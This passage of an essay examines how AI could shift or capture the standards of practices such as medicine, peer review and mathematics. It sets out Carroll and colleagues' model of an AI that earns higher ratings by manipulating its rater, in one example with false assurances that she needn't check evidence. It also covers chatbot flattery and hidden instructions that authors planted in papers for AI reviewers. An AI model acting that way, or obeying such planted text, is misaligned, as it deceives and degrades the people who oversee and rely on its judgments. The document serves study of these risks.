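Measuring survival instead of blood sugar works because almost everyone agrees that intensive care should keep patients alive. In other parts of medicine, people have to decide what to measure before they can tell whether a new method is better, and that decision is partly a medical one.

In January 2026, for example, Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

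The share of cancers found at screening can rise without any benefit to patients, even though it seems a natural measure of success. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Suppose that screening finds 74 cancers and misses 26 that women discover later, so the share is 74%. A new system then finds the same 74, plus 30 harmless ones, and still misses the same 26. The share rises to 104 out of 130, or 80%, but no woman is better off, and 30 may have surgery they don't need.

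Cancers that appear between screenings are a better guide for this purpose, because screening missed them and they tend to grow faster. The Swedish result on this measure is encouraging, though chance could explain it. It also doesn't show how many women will live longer, which would take many more years to learn. An AI whose objective was to raise the share of cancers found would not need to wait for that evidence. Doctors have to consider how much unnecessary treatment is acceptable for each dangerous cancer caught early, and their answer may change as treatments become milder.

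In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a medical case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), it reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

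Those differences are too large for a hospital to ignore. But the cases were simulations, with a correct diagnosis to find and no real patient to treat. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or get better before anyone knows what was wrong. Sometimes the best thing a doctor can do for a frail person is to stop testing, because no possible result would change the treatment. If hospitals began to rate all their doctors by how often they named the disease, some of the judgement behind such decisions would disappear without anybody deciding that it didn't matter.

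### Changing the judge

The AI can change the doctors' standards as well as follow them, because doctors who read its reports every day will gradually come to expect reports like those. If developers reward the AI for meeting the doctors' standards, it may earn the most reward by making those standards easier to meet.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a mathematical model of this problem. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Theirs allows the reward function to change:

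$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states of the world and $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible states of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and moods, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function of someone in state of mind $\theta$. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next state of mind, given the present ones and the AI's action. A single action can therefore affect both the work and the person who judges it.

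Suppose Dr Amin rates an AI's report once a month for two months. She starts with a careful standard, under which a thorough report gets 6 and a short, confident verdict gets 3. Each verdict includes an assurance that she needn't check the evidence, and reading one shifts her to a quick standard, under which a verdict gets 10 and a thorough report gets 4. Reading a thorough report shifts her back to the careful standard.

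| What the AI writes | Total of her ratings at the time | Total by her original standard | Total by her final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough reports in both months | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Confident verdicts in both months | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An AI that maximises her ratings will write confident verdicts. It loses 3 points in the first month but gains 4 in the second, only because she has changed. Carroll and colleagues use a more dramatic example, in which an AI turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points the first time it does this and gains 100 each time after that, so its total is positive from the third step.

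Many existing systems are trained in ways that resemble one of these columns. A recommender system that learns from clicks collects ratings at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots to judging by the final standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They suggest this helps explain why chatbots flatter their users.

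Judging everything by Dr Amin's original standard would solve the problem in this example. But if she had started with the quick standard, the AI would try to keep her on it, even if she later had good reasons to become more careful. Following the original standard can also lead a person to reject it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his earlier ambition.

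Planning over a shorter period has mixed effects. An AI that looked only one month ahead would write Dr Amin a thorough report, since 6 is more than 3. But it would also choose clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. An AI that planned further ahead would avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should do when a person's standards can change, and find a flaw in each.

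| Whose standard counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's standard at each moment | The AI can gain by changing it |
| Their standard at the end | The AI can gain even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Their standard at the start | It can become locked in, and the person may later be miserable |
| The standards they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
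| Their standard at each moment, if the AI leaves the natural course of their standards unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their standard now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and may still choose clickbait |
| One standard that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Every standard the person could come to have | Often the only acceptable plan is to do nothing |

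The last definition is meant to avoid taking sides between standards. A plan is acceptable only if it is at least as good as having no AI by every standard the person could reach. Among the acceptable plans, the AI picks one that no other improves on by one standard without being worse by another. Suppose having no AI is worth 11 points to Dr Amin over the two months by either standard. Thorough reports are worth 12 by the careful standard but only 8 by the quick one, and confident verdicts are worth 20 by the quick standard but only 6 by the careful one. No mix of the two is worth at least 11 by both standards, so under this definition the AI should write nothing.

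The numbers don't show that Dr Amin's careful standard was better, though most people would say it was. Suppose instead that the one finding that mattered had been getting lost in long reports, and she learned to look for it by reading the short verdicts. The table would be the same, but the change would be an improvement. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story about the same mathematics can make the AI's influence look desirable.

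MacIntyre and Laudan would ask why Dr Amin's standard changed, which the model doesn't record. Its reward functions score what happens under each standard but can't directly score the change from one standard to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest extending the model. For a practice, the extension could reward the AI for changing her mind with a sound trial and penalise it for doing so with false assurance. This is close to Grietzer's idea that people should influence a practice through good work. But the AI could still choose which sound trials to show her, so she would need other sources too.

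Carroll and colleagues think their model could also cover the changing norms of a whole society. They are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. A friend who sees Derek growing miserable would probably talk to him about it before deciding which of his changing preferences to serve.

### Standards that stop changing

An AI that always deferred to a profession's original standards would protect it from one kind of manipulation but also preserve its mistakes. Mistakes can become entrenched even if nobody chooses to keep standards fixed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with apparent authority, and then learn from people whose confidence has grown as a result. They predict that this loop will eventually lead a population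 to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with new evidence.

Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The quantity could be the best number of days in bed after an operation, and the people could be 100 surgeons who each learn something from their own patients. The surgeons tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each surgeon then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes that surgeon's own opinion. The next time the AI asks the surgeons what they believe, it counts the same evidence again.

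If $N$ is the number of surgeons plus the AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each surgeon's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each surgeon gives to the AI's, the group is certain to miss the truth when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 surgeons, setting both weights slightly above 0.1 is enough. The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence is multiplied on each trip round the loop. At 0.9, a surgeon's early impression counts for 0.9 of its original weight after one trip and 0.81 after two, so it fades and new patients correct it. At 1.1, it counts for 1.21 after two trips and about 2.6 after ten, so evidence from new patients can't catch up. In all 15 simulations that Qiu and colleagues ran with the factor at 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

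The result depends on the surgeons never noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group gets larger, which would lower the weights. An AI that learned from something other than people's opinions, or surgeons who checked its claims, could also pull the group back towards the truth.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people began with opinions from a Reddit forum on subjects such as population decline. The authority appeared to be an expert but got all its views from the group. On all four subjects, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans, since the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no access to new facts.

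For evidence from real use, they analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote about morality, politics and religion. If models pass people's ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On the main measure, variety did start to fall faster at all three version changes they could study.

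The other results were mixed. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. A loss of variety is also much weaker than lock-in, since opinions can converge for good reasons, as doctors' opinions about bloodletting did.

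The mechanism is still a plausible danger for a practice that relies heavily on one AI. Qiu and colleagues mention science, where both authors and reviewers may use language models and reinforce the models' preferences. In medicine, an AI might learn what good care is from notes that an earlier version helped doctors write. MacIntyre's and Laudan's tests would then be of little use, because fewer people would hold the unusual opinions that lead someone to look for failures.

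Medicine's best protection against drift is evidence that doesn't depend on opinions the AI has influenced, such as whether patients in a randomised trial live or die. An AI could help by proposing trials of treatments that everyone agrees on, since little more than a quarter of the trials and other studies that Prasad and colleagues examined tested established practices. It could also record which doctors formed their opinion before consulting it, and give their agreement more weight than agreement it had helped to produce.

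## How outside interests capture a practice

A practice is captured when its standards bend to suit an outside interest, such as a drug company, a university's managers or the owner of an AI. Randomised trials, for example, cost money, and the people who pay for them may prefer one result to another. Capture differs from the imagined hospital department's drift away from good evidence, which benefited nobody.

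### Why practices need what threatens them

MacIntyre thinks this danger is permanent because practices cannot last long without institutions, such as hospitals for medicine and clubs for chess. Institutions have to raise money, and they reward people with money, power and status. *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation* (Beadle and Moore, 2006) quotes him calling the ideals of a practice "always vulnerable to the acquisitiveness of the institution". He thinks practices could not resist this pressure without justice, courage and truthfulness. He also regards building and sustaining an institution, such as a hospital, as a practice.

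Internal and external goods usually depend on each other. *Why Business Cannot Be a Practice* (Beadle, 2008) retells a joke about a business graduate who advises a philharmonic orchestra and within weeks has reduced it to a synthesiser. The graduate had not understood that people buy tickets to hear an orchestra play well.

MacIntyre's best example of the conflict compares two fishing crews. One crew fishes for wages and its owners' profit, and would give up fishing if something else paid better. The other puts excellence in fishing, and the life that goes with it, ahead of money. In a good year both might catch the same fish with the same nets, but they would behave differently if someone offered more for the boats than the fish were worth.

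Sinnicks (2017), in *Moral Education at Work*, points out that MacIntyre ties the good of the devoted fishing crew to the common goods of family, crew and local community, which probably matter more to its members than the fishing does. People can also join for the pay and stay for the relationships, much as MacIntyre hoped the child who plays chess for candy would stop caring about the candy.

Productive practices such as farming are more exposed to capture than games such as chess. Someone can lose at chess regularly and still be an excellent player, but a farmer who regularly fails to produce food, droughts aside, is not an excellent farmer. Sinnicks concludes that results have to matter more in productive practices than in chess. A good farmer might accept a method that made the work duller if it fed many more people, but nobody would want only machines to play chess, however brilliantly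 they played. So a change that makes a practice more efficient but less satisfying isn't always capture, and it matters whether the gain goes to the people the practice serves.

Aircraft engineering is another productive practice. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* uses Boeing as a warning about short-term thinking. Before it merged with McDonnell Douglas, the company had long centred its corporate vision on engineering excellence. Years after the merger, two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

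### When a measure replaces a value

Institutions can change what people care about without bribing or threatening them, through a process the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen tells of a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they cared about, and they probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

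In value capture, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number. That version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to their own circumstances. This differs from Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking what people want, because value capture may lead people to stop wanting whatever the measure leaves out.

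Nguyen's main example is American law schools, based on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Some schools used to specialise in academic research, some in corporate law and others in serving poor communities, so applicants had to think about which they wanted. Then *US News & World Report* began ranking them all on one list. Schools with unusual missions fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants as a result, so most gave those missions up. Administrators might have done this reluctantly, without changing their own values, but many applicants began to care about the ranking itself and took the "best" school to be whichever ranked highest.

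Outside interests can capture a practice even without material rewards. The United Nations published a ranking of countries by quality of life, along with a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their places on the list, although no money depended on their rank.

Rankings can capture philosophers too. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says he entered philosophy for its large, strange questions, became obsessed with journal and department rankings, and wrote "philosophy that bored me" to climb them. According to a talk abstract on Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, the designers of such measures usually have some outside interest in mind, such as making a large institution easier to manage.

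Nguyen accepts some uses of numbers. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop counting if they don't. Nguyen describes a case more worrying for AI, called application capture, in which people keep describing their values in the same words but judge each piece of work by the measure. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth and still judge a paper by its citation count. An AI trained on ratings could likewise describe good medicine well while choosing its actions by what raters reward, so asking about its values wouldn't reveal the problem.

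### How careful laboratories lose

A measure can lower standards even if nobody comes to care about it. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, who study cultural evolution, demonstrated this with a computer model in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Their model contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of power $W$, the chance that it detects an effect that is really there, and a level of effort $e$, meaning the care it takes to avoid mistakes. Its chance of "finding" an effect that isn't there is

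$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)\,e}$$

More effort reduces false alarms but takes time. In each period, a laboratory with effort $e$ starts a new study with probability $1-0.2\log_{10}e$. Journals publish only positive results. With $W$ at 0.8, the starting effort of 75 gives the familiar false-alarm rate of 5%, and the lowest possible effort of 1 gives 67%. These formulas imply the following results over 100 periods.

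| | Careful laboratory ($e=75$) | Careless laboratory ($e=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62.5 | 100 |
| True findings published | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 60.0 |
| Total publications | 7.8 | 68.0 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much. It even publishes more true findings, though readers can't tell which ones they are.

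In every period, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the best publication record founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with small random changes. This represents successful scientists placing their students in jobs. Over the generations, effort falls towards its minimum and most published findings end up false. This happens because careful laboratories leave fewer successors, even though no laboratory fakes a result or lowers its standards to get ahead.

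Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies. A laboratory earned one point for publishing a result and lost 100 if another laboratory failed to replicate it. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, because some careless laboratories escaped checking, and their high scores made them the most likely to found new laboratories.

The model is a problem for MacIntyre's reliance on the virtues. Even if every scientist in it were truthful and brave, the slow ones would still disappear. It also complicates the earlier story of Ines. Her wish for credit gave her a reason to report her real result, but such a wish can keep a scientist honest about a study without giving her any reason to do it well.

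It is less clear how closely real science resembles the model. Smaldino and McElreath reviewed six decades of surveys of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences and found no improvement, with an average power of only about 24% to detect small effects. That fits a system in which nobody gets promoted for better methods, but the model predicts a steady decline in effort, and the surveys show only that power failed to improve.

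The model also doesn't let scientists think harder about which hypotheses to test. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin added that option in *The Natural Selection of Good Science* (2021). The laboratories in their model could spend effort on theory to find hypotheses that were more likely to be true, and under some conditions high effort persisted even without replication. This is plausible because only about 6% of the careful laboratory's publications would be false if half the hypotheses were true instead of a tenth. Rewarding publication is therefore most dangerous in fields with weak theories, where scientists can easily get a surprising result and have trouble recognising when it is wrong.

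### An AI has an owner

An AI that takes part in medicine doesn't earn a salary, but the company that owns it has customers and investors. A doctor who works for a company also belongs to a profession, may have a licence to lose, and can resign. None of this is true of the AI, and its owner can retrain it.

Suppose a company sells hospitals both scanners and an AI that reads the scans. It could release several versions of the AI, see which ones hospitals renewed and which led to the most scanning, and build the next version from those. After a few rounds, the AI might recommend a second scan in every doubtful case, with a respectable medical reason each time, even though nobody had told it to recommend unnecessary scans. This is the same kind of selection as in the model of laboratories, and the engineers could sincerely believe they were improving the product. Customers could also push the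 AI in a bad direction. If busy doctors like Dr Amin renew the AI that gives short, confident verdicts, a more careful AI will lose the contract.

Some reviewers already use AI in peer review, where researchers uphold science's standards by judging one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially written or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to answer the authors' replies. In November 2025, the detection company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% of reviews for the next ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated.

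Reviews written with AI help can affect which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared similar papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and found that these reviews tended to give higher scores. A borderline paper that received one was 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* found 17 research papers in which authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments.

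All of these figures except the count of hidden instructions depend on software that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, and a reviewer who uses AI to tidy their English may still have done all the judging themselves. Machine-learning researchers are also unusually likely to use AI tools, so the figures are weak evidence about reviewing in medicine or history.

AI can also improve reviewing. In a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had an AI point out vague or mistaken comments to reviewers before authors saw them. Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers who got this feedback revised their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The AI served as what Grietzer calls a support practice, leaving the verdict to the reviewer.

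People learn to judge papers partly by reviewing them, so a field that replaces its reviewers with AI may have fewer people able to notice when the AI's judgments are poor. It also loses the variety of thousands of human reviewers with different blind spots. If one company's model did most of the reviewing, authors could learn what it scores highly and write for it, and the company could shift the whole field's standards with an update. The problem would be worse if the same model had also written many of the papers. In the AI version of Picbreeder, for example, the AI raters gave perfect marks to the system's own pictures of drinks cans.

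### Practices that were bad to begin with

Some critics think MacIntyre is too trusting about what practices were like before outside interests captured them. Elizabeth Frazer and Nicola Lacey (1994), in *MacIntyre, feminism and the concept of practice*, argue that men have exercised power over women through practices, including law, medicine and the universities. On their reading, MacIntyre ties the virtues so closely to practices that he has trouble explaining how a practice could be evil, and he has no theory of power. He imagines practices changing much as footballers might agree that a different offside rule would improve the game, but women often had no part in a practice, or had much less say than men over what counted as doing it well.

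MacIntyre allows that evil practices may exist, though he doubts that torture, for example, meets his definition. His main reply is that practices are only the first of three stages in his account of virtue. People also have to ask how a practice fits into a whole human life, and how that life fits into a tradition whose members still argue about what is good. The painter Paul Gauguin left his family to paint, and the standards of painting can't settle whether he should have. MacIntyre also thinks people can consistently use a virtue such as justice to condemn a practice, even if they first learned justice by taking part in practices. In his response to Frazer and Lacey, he adds that excluding women harmed the practices as well as the women.

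Bernacchio and Sinnicks tell a story from medicine that supports that last point. Elizabeth Blackwell was the first woman to become a doctor in the United States. When she applied to Geneva Medical College in New York, the students had to vote on her application and assumed it was a joke. She later contributed to medicine and warned her own students against "blind acceptance of what is called 'authority'". Her work was good by standards that male doctors already held, so by those standards they had been wrong to exclude women.

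The reply explains how people can criticise a practice, but it doesn't answer Frazer and Lacey's stronger complaint, which was about how people outside the practice get a hearing. Elizabeth Blackwell got into medical school through a misunderstanding. An AI that had faithfully learned medicine from the doctors of the 1840s would probably have helped them reject her, even if no outside interest had tampered with it.

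### Keeping money out and critics in

A practice that shuts out all outsiders will be hard to corrupt with money but also hard to correct. Bernacchio and Sinnicks argue that practitioners should listen to outside critics, even those who want the practice abolished. Grietzer's filter suggests a way to distinguish critics, who offer arguments or better work that practitioners can examine and reject, from captors, who change what practitioners get paid for.

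One way to limit capture is to fund a practice separately from the outside interests. In 2019 Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens extended the bad-science model to include funders who hold a lottery among all proposals that meet a minimum standard of rigour. Laboratories in the model still had an incentive to publish as much as they could, but false findings became less common. Somebody still has to judge rigour, and an outside interest would naturally try to influence that person. For a hospital's AI, the equivalent would be for someone other than the seller to choose the tests and pay for them.

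In the 2019 model, the literature contained fewer false findings when journals published more negative results and reviewed papers better. But unless funders also rewarded rigour, laboratories were less likely to change how they worked, so careless ones could keep multiplying even as criticism corrected the record.

The right to leave protects people more than it protects AIs. Members of a fishing crew can find another boat if the owners stop caring about fishing. An AI can't leave its owner, though a hospital can stop using an AI if it has kept its own records and enough doctors who can still read a scan. Leaving is also harder when everyone uses the same measure. A law student who despises the rankings may still need to go to a highly ranked school, because employers look at the rankings.

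Having many institutions, like having many reviewers, helps protect a practice from capture only if they differ. Spinoza ground lenses and Hume worked as a librarian, but almost all professional philosophers now work in universities that count publications in similar ways. A single ranking was enough to make America's many law schools alike. Ten hospitals that buy AI from ten companies may likewise end up with the same standards if all ten companies trained their models on the same ratings.

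Regulators can set limits on a practice without defining excellence in it. *Practices, governance, and politics* (Sinnicks, 2014) argues that outsiders can't understand a practice's internal goods well enough to write general rules for promoting them, and that regulation is a more plausible way to apply MacIntyre's ideas to business. For example, a government can forbid the seller of an AI from earning a commission on the scans the AI recommends without having a theory of good radiology.

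Fixed objectives can also be captured, because somebody has to write them. Suppose a hospital's AI scores each treatment by its health benefit minus a weight $\lambda$ times its cost in thousands of pounds. A treatment that brings 8 points of benefit and costs £50,000 scores 3 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the AI recommends it. If an insurer persuades the hospital to raise $\lambda$ to 0.2, the score falls to −2, and patients stop getting the treatment. This change can be made in one meeting, whereas changing a profession's idea of good care usually takes years.

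If an insurer changes a number in the score an AI maximises, an auditor can find the number and ask who changed it. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how radiologists came to see a second scan as routine. But an AI that only maximises the score has no grounds for objecting to the new number. An AI that had learned medicine from doctors could point out that patients were now going without a treatment they needed, unless the insurer had also paid for the AI's training.

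## Mathematics in 2026 as a test case

Mathematics is Grietzer's main example of a practice. In 2026, AI systems solved many of the field's most famous problems, sometimes with proofs that nobody could follow, and mathematicians had to work out what they wanted from a solution besides correctness.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. By the company's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and covered special cases of another 27%.

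In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in computer science had assumed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. This 1859 conjecture places the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. In early December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems had become superhuman at solving open problems, and that this was unprecedented in the history of science.

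The Riemann proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Without needing to know why the hypothesis is true, volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

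### Problem-solving as a proxy

Mathematicians had begun to organise before most of these results appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says mathematicians should protect proofs that give people understanding as well as certainty, and their own freedom to choose the direction of their research. It warns that researchers may start to favour questions because machines can handle them, regardless of how important experts think they are. It also asks mathematicians to give credit and responsibility only to humans. Michael Harris, one of its writers, complains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) that publicity from AI companies distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for.

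The declaration also explains why AI developers like mathematics so much. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so developers can generate huge numbers of problems and use the checker's results as feedback for training. But a proof checker measures only correctness, not other qualities on Tao's list, such as beauty and taste.

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm the subject by using those problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

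The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, because people couldn't do it without them. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. If an AI can produce a solution that people learn little from, a solution is no longer such a good sign. This is another case of Goodhart's law, since AI companies have made solving famous problems a target. The medallists add that rushed announcements often fail to credit earlier work, and they share Tao's worry about the training of students.

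Tao made a similar point in August. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), mathematicians used to rely on outcomes alone to show the value of their work. Tao says this worked until people found a way "to automate outcomes without process".

*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why a correct proof might do harm, even though mathematicians could ignore it. Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work they leave themselves by writing code in a hurry. Cohn thinks AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. Somebody then has to work through them, but mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it.

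Cohn also says that a list of open problems is usually an invitation, though people sometimes mistake it for a request for help. Someone who accepts the invitation benefits from the guidance of whoever chose the problem, and in return tries to help others understand the solution and poses new problems where possible. For example, Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years. Cohn would have liked to solve it first, but Viazovska's solution opened up several lines of work that Cohn could join.

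So an unreadable solution can use up a good problem while teaching mathematicians little. A student could still work on the problem, but would no longer be the first to solve it, and may find it hard to get a job by explaining something a machine has already proved. As Cohn recognises, this harm depends on how mathematicians reward one another. They could change those norms, which Cohn expects to evolve, perhaps quickly.

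### Gowers, Nguyen and the case against the declaration

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration, including the claim that people learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. Part of the theorem implies that two consecutive cubes never differ by a cube, so Gowers wrote out the differences between cubes, and then the differences between those:

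| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 6, 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6, 6 |

Every number in the last row is 6, which is $3\times2\times1$. Gowers found that the last row for fourth powers is also constant, at $4\times3\times2\times1$, and that for $n$th powers it is $n!$. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when the subject came up at school, Gowers understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

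Gowers didn't sign the declaration because it makes understanding the primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a very important means to that, others mainly want to understand and see problems as the means, and many are somewhere in between. Gowers thinks this range has been good for mathematics, at least until now, and doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong.

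This is a good objection to the declaration's wording. It also gives a real example of the difficulty Grietzer left in a footnote, that one field may have several standards of excellence. A developer who trained an AI on the medallists' statement would be taking a side in a disagreement among excellent mathematicians.

Problem-solvers may have no less to fear from AI than theory-builders. A mathematician who loves solving problems may feel about a machine's solution much as a climber who enjoys the climb would feel about being beaten to the summit by a helicopter. A theory-builder can at least look for ideas in the solution. Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis, and he has lost something personally. His research group in Cambridge studied how people prove theorems to teach computers to do the same, and language models have now learned to prove them without the group's help.

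Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration. (He is not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who wrote about value capture.) In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. Geometric constructions came first, then symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't digested. Nguyen concludes that formally checked machine proofs add to what mathematicians can build on.

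Nguyen's history fits MacIntyre's view that practices have no goals "fixed for all time". An AI trained to do mathematics as people did it in 1950 would have had to reject many later proofs. But the history shows only that standards can change, and a particular change could still be for the worse. Perhaps no single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, but people wrote its parts and could explain them to one another, whereas a machine proof may have no part that anyone has understood yet.

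His other comparison is less convincing. He says that finding a ship's longitude once took great ingenuity, and nobody mourns that skill now that satellites do the job. But sailors wanted to know where they were and would have welcomed the answer from any source. On Cohn's account, people who pose open problems often want something other than the answer.

The same article includes a reply by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own institutions. Departments count papers and citations, and postdocs compete on publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. If he is right, value capture began in mathematics long before AI companies arrived.

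Human proofs were not always easy to read either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking every step of an early handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. Fortnow thinks readers are better off now in one respect, because they can ask an AI for help when they get stuck.

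### Answers and solutions

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain how Fortnow could check a whole proof and still be unable to say why it worked. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, as an argument whose validity a machine can check, from an intelligible notion, as an argument that gives people ideas they can grasp, share and reuse. In the past a proof usually met both standards, since nobody could write an enormously complicated valid argument without grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce valid arguments that don't give people such ideas. De Toffoli and Duede compare OpenAI's bare answer on Navier–Stokes to the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

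OpenAI also published a written argument for its Navier–Stokes result. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so the computer hadn't checked the argument that readers were studying.

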